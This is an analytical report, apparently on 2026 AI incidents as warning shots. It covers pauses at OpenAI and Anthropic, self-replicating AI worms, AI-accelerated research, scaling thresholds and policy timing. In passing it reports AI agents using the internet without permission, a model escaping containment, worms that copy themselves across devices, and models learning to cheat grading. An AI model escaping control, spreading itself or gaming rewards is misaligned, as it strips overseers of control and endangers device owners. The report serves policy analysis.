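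### Other governments and China

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but he has no power to make them do so.

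China has favoured international rules on AI for longer than the current American administration has. Chinese regulators have required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But neither the assessments nor Li's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes. The assessments deal largely with what chatbots tell the public, and Li proposed sharing the technology more widely as well as managing its risks. China's absence from the Paris Call could reflect its relations with the sponsors as much as its view of the danger.

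The most concrete step between the United States and China was a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei credits the White House with moving to establish it in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. Like the teletype hotline of 1963, it could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. It would also let each government warn the other about an AI system spreading across borders, but it would not let either check what the other was building.

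### Which changes the incidents caused

On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, so the announcement cannot have prompted that call. Anthropic said then that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Amodei also argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were moving much too slowly for AI.

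| Action | What was already under way | What the incidents probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models (June) | Government concern about hacking ability | Nothing, since the public did not yet know of them |
| Employees' letter (July) | Anthropic's call for a way to pause | Some urgency |
| Slower work on Astra (7 August) | OpenAI's policy required it | Little, since Astra took no part in the attack |
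| OpenAI's first pause (August) | The restrictions on Astra | Much of the motive, and limits on internet access |
| Amodei's call (September) | His worry about self-improvement | One of his two stated reasons |
| OpenAI's second pause (September) | The August monitoring rules | Nearly all of the motive |
| White House accord (September) | The June order on vetting models | The promise about unintended hacking |

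OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both the attack and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for the August measures, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. TechSpot wondered how much Senator Sanders's threat had influenced the timing. The second pause is the clearest case of an incident prompting a change, since OpenAI stopped the work after a model escaped and resumed it after adding safeguards against further escapes.

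The incidents seem to have had the most influence on how companies contain and monitor their models, and the least on how capable those models are allowed to become. Three Mile Island and the Morris worm had the same kind of effect. Containment was also the easiest to change, since OpenAI could disconnect its training runs from the internet without asking a rival or a legislature.

Whether the attack was a warning shot therefore depends on whose minds it had to change. Amodei was already worried about AI, but he says the attack helped convince him that slowing down was necessary, and he controls one of the few companies that can build frontier models. The polls don't show a comparable change among the public. Trump accepted that some precautions were needed but did not accept binding ones. An incident can change the minds of a few powerful people and still lead to little if each needs the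 others to act.

### Suspicions of self-interest

Critics have accused the companies of using the alarm for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry might shape regulation to serve itself. A large company can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and a leading company gains if the law slows everyone behind it. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

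In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about this bill, that it was too weak. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, required no licence for evaluators, and overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

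Both complaints can be right. A company that wanted to protect its position would prefer rules that burden smaller rivals without stopping its own next model. However, Amodei's November plan would let officials block Anthropic's training too, and his proposed waiting period would bind the company with the most advanced model first. Anthropic would risk a lot by seeking an advantage on those terms. The leaked bill is better evidence for the critics, because legislators could have enacted it as written.

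OpenAI's motives are also mixed. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, the company was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. Pausing training would have freed chips to serve customers, so OpenAI may have had less to lose from a pause than at another time. But Altman also said the company would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which does not fit the theory that it was advertising danger to raise money from the public. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

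In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or hype, because companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks and investors can sue if they don't.

A company can benefit from a warning that is true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about its future is inevitable. But he objects to letting Amodei, whose company he thought was winning the race, decide how the industry should restrain itself. Sacks also distrusts Amodei, but he praised the six companies for "accepting responsibility" when they promised in September to police themselves, two weeks after Karpf had warned against leaving that job to them.

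## Would a warning leave enough time to act?

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in 2026 because they ran on its own computers. A worm spreading across other people's computers would be harder to stop. If an AI company's research suddenly sped up, people outside the company might not notice.

### What an escaped model would need to improve

A model that had copied itself across weak devices could become more capable only by training a successor or finding one that someone else had trained.

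Household devices have far too little compute for serious training. Even if a worm could devote a network the size of Kimwolf, with the compute of about 40 H100 chips, entirely to training, it would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 200 years to perform 10²⁶. Slow home internet connections would make both times much longer.

The worm would also need data. As it spread, it could record which attacks worked and use that record to train its small model a little further, which takes much less compute than training a new one. This might make the worm better at breaking into machines, though probably not at much else.

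Downloading a better model would be easier. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and a worm could switch to a newer one whenever somebody released one small enough to run on its devices. It would then improve as fast as open-weight models did, without doing any research. A system that captured thousands of chips in a data centre could train its own successor, but the companies that own such chips are already using AI to improve AI.

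### Self-improvement inside AI companies

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evidence they could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's index of ability tests, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

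Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Perhaps the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to such tests.

A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. But AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and researchers had seen only "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

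Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate what Claude did.

OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported in September. In November OpenAI said that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

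This unevenness limits how much a company can speed up. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it instant, the engineer works only twice as fast overall. Anthropic has run into this problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more code, the company's staff struggled to review it all.

On the day OpenAI published the figure of 3.1, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

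### How much faster researchers must work

Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, gives an example that helps explain why. In the example, a developer normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods each year, which together are worth nine times as much compute (3 × 3). If progress doubled, one year would bring two years of gains, worth 81 times as much compute (9 × 9).

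If the compute itself still grew only threefold, better methods would have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain. Methods normally take three years to improve that much (3 × 3 × 3), so research on them would have to go three times as fast.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × C), where L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. If C stays the same, L must rise ninefold to triple the rate of discovery. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that L must rise about tenfold, though the figure could be substantially more or less.

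Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The two figures agree, but this is only weak evidence for Cotra's model because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey about this and judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

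Cotra is more concerned that each better model may speed up work on the next. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its speed doubles again after each step that would once have taken two years. The first step would take 12 months, the second six, and the third three. Mathematically, an endless series of these steps would fit into 24 months. In practice, something would slow progress down, such as a shortage of chips or work that only people could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published assessment.

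### A warning that outsiders cannot check

Hugging Face published an account of the attack on it within days, but a speedup in research has no victim to report it. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

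Even METR could publish little of what it had learned. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and forecasts of future progress. Anthropic had also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. AP (2026) reported METR's main finding on the day it came out, but readers could not check much of it themselves.

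Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI to progress at twice the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from other figures in the private version.

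METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that on 9 November the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

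Cotra had called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot, but she considers METR's assessment much more important. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and it measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may not reflect broader ability. Even so, METR's assessment may have been both the most important warning of 2026 and the hardest for outsiders to examine.

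### Doublings and deadlines

If a worm's infections of household devices doubled every three days, roughly as Zhou and Freeman estimated, it would spread from one device to more than a million in 60 days, after 20 doublings. The table assumes that somebody recognises the worm on day 30, and that legal deadlines start and Congress passes the SAFE AI Act the same day.

| Event | Day | Infected devices |
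|---|---|---|
| Somebody recognises the worm | 30 | 1,024 |
| A report is due in New York, after 72 hours | 33 | 2,048 |
| A report is due in California, after 15 days | 45 | 32,768 |
| The worm passes one million devices | 60 | 1,048,576 |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act start, after 18 months | About 578 | The worm ran out of devices long ago |

California's deadline has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

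Both laws apply to AI developers, so neither would do much about a criminal who released a worm. The developer of an open-weight model might not know that a worm was using it. California's law also leaves out many near misses. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if somebody dies or is injured, although the law separately covers some cases where a model deceives its developer.

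Detection may take longer than reporting. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face a day after discovering it, which would have met a 72-hour reporting deadline. But its agents had been active for nine days before that discovery.

Defenders can fight a worm without waiting for a new law. At this rate the number of infections grows by 26% a day, so cleaning about 21% of the infected devices each day would stop the growth. Defenders would have to work much faster against the worm in a simulator that Palisade Research built from its replication experiments. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that, under ideal conditions, the simulated worm produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. At that rate, a worm would reach a million machines in less than 18 hours.

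Palisade stresses that this is an upper limit, and the Toronto worm spread far more slowly. But if a worm came close to Palisade's limit, only automatic defences would act in time.

Self-improvement takes months rather than hours, but governments also act slowly. If AI keeps progressing at twice its old rate, the 18 months before the SAFE AI Act took full effect would bring three years' worth of progress at the old rate. If progress also sped up as in the earlier example, those months would bring four years' worth. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, which is fast by the standards of most official inquiries, but at Anthropic's current pace that is enough time for about five months' worth of progress at the old rate.

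### How soon might AGI arrive?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years and says he is "updating nearer and nearer", The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, would arrive before 2028.

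Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than actually helping, and that they are learning to cheat the grading.

Other forecasts extrapolate from trends. Mowshowitz quotes one by the writer Benjamin Todd, which uses Anthropic's figures on who leads its research. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the data cover only a few months, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

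The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt such short timelines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and many kinds of knowledge come only from real-world experience. On this view, a system that excelled at tests would still need years to gain much influence, and institutions could use that time to adapt.

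Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes a popular piece of evidence for rapid progress, METR's earlier graph of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Of the graph's 170 tasks, 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven were complex AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. The article argues that METR should have given more prominence to its results on realistic work.

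The sceptics' arguments are now somewhat weaker when applied to work inside AI companies. A developer can give its researchers a new model immediately, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, and METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't depend on the disputed graph. But that estimate also relies on well-specified tasks, and in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work. AI may therefore speed up research that has clear measures of success long before it can do nearly everything people do.

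If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, about seven months after the date by which Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably exist. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the delay would matter much less. Lawmakers who don't know who is right should probably worry more about starting too late, though rushed rules may be hard to fix.

### The odds that a warning leads to action

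Suppose there is a 90% chance that a warning occurs, an 80% chance that people recognise it, a 40% chance that it persuades decision-makers to do enough, and a 30% chance that they do it in time. The chance that all four happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the steps.

| Step | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this step improves by 10 points | Overall chance if this step is certain |
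|---|---|---|---|
| A warning occurs | 90% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| People recognise it | 80% | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| It persuades decision-makers | 40% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| They act in time | 30% | 11.5% | 28.8% |

On these numbers, timing matters most. Guaranteeing a warning would add only one percentage point to the overall chance, while guaranteeing that decision-makers acted in time would more than triple it. Someone who expects AI systems to hide their intentions until they can win would assign a much lower chance to a warning, perhaps 10%. The overall chance would then be about 1%, and whether a warning occurred would matter most.

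The steps also affect one another. In the two examples that follow, decision-makers still have, on average, a 40% chance of being persuaded and a 30% chance of acting in time.

Suppose half of all warnings are mild and come early, with a 50% chance of leaving enough time to act but only a 10% chance of persuading decision-makers. The other half are severe, with a 70% chance of persuading them but only a 10% chance of leaving enough time. The overall chance falls from 9% to about 4%, because the warnings that persuade people tend to come too late.

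Now imagine that AI progresses slowly in half of all cases and quickly in the other half. If progress is slow, decision-makers have a 70% chance of being persuaded and a 55% chance of acting in time. If it is fast, the chances are 10% and 5%. The overall chance rises to about 14%, because persuasion and good timing tend to occur together. Nearly all of that chance comes from the slow cases, so a government could improve its odds by slowing AI down before any warning.

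There may also be more than one warning. If three independent warnings each had a 9% chance of succeeding, there would be a 24% chance that at least one succeeded. Real warnings would not be independent, since the same companies and governments would respond to each. Later warnings would also leave less time to act.

People may also act without an accident, as biologists did before Asilomar. Evidence of what a model can do may be enough to prompt action, as it seems to have been when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June. If there were a 10% chance of restraint whenever the warning route failed, the total chance of restraint would rise from about 9% to 18%.

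### Deciding in advance

Companies and governments can act faster if they have already agreed what would trigger a response. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, for example, its safety policy already required it to, so the company didn't have to write a new rule first.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, went further by committing the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

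The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds, none of them for self-replication:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage
- AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up

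Anthropic downgraded self-replication to a checkpoint in October 2024, explaining that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify stricter safeguards. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI research, shifting its attention from self-replication toward self-improvement.

Live in the Future suggests that commercial incentives help explain why Anthropic stopped treating self-replication as a trigger. Anthropic's stated reason may still be sound, but when a company loosens a threshold as its models become more capable, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because it learned something or because it gave in to pressure.

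A rewrite in February 2026 also replaced the original promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
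| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| Neither applies | No promise to delay, but it "would strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic cannot be sure of a long lead because OpenAI and Google are close behind, and it would struggle to get strong evidence about every competitor's safety. Its November announcement that it had met the threshold therefore did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic (2026) has stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that leaves the decision until it would lose the most by stopping.

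A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Suppose Anthropic had to pause when progress doubled, and its best evidence was METR's estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The company would have to pause if it were required to show that the figure was below two, but it could continue if critics had to show that the figure was above two. The first rule would cause more unnecessary pauses, and the second would allow more late ones. An agreement that didn't specify which rule applied would probably lead to a dispute during an emergency.

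A threshold can be hard to define as well as to measure. Anthropic revised its definition of dramatic acceleration twice in 2026, in April and July. In July, it decided not to count cases where AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady, because the trend might continue. But if one of those obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, then disappeared, progress could accelerate suddenly without any warning from the threshold.

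Reporting rules could also cover near misses, such as escapes from test environments that hurt nobody, so that a regulator could look for patterns across companies. If a regulator had learned in May that OpenAI's agents were using the internet without permission and had questioned the company, the security team might have known what to look for in July.

Shutdown systems can save even more time, but only on machines that somebody controls. They also need regular testing, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed when the company needed it in September. No comparable system exists for household devices, but manufacturers and internet providers could agree in advance on who may block infected devices and how quickly.

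If measures like these raised the chance of acting in time from 30% to 60%, the overall chance in the earlier example would double to 17%. But they would need political support before any disaster had created it, and governments would have to develop ways of checking on rivals in advance. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted the option of a verifiable pause. That option doesn't yet exist between the United States and China, and registering chips, training inspectors and testing monitoring equipment could take years.
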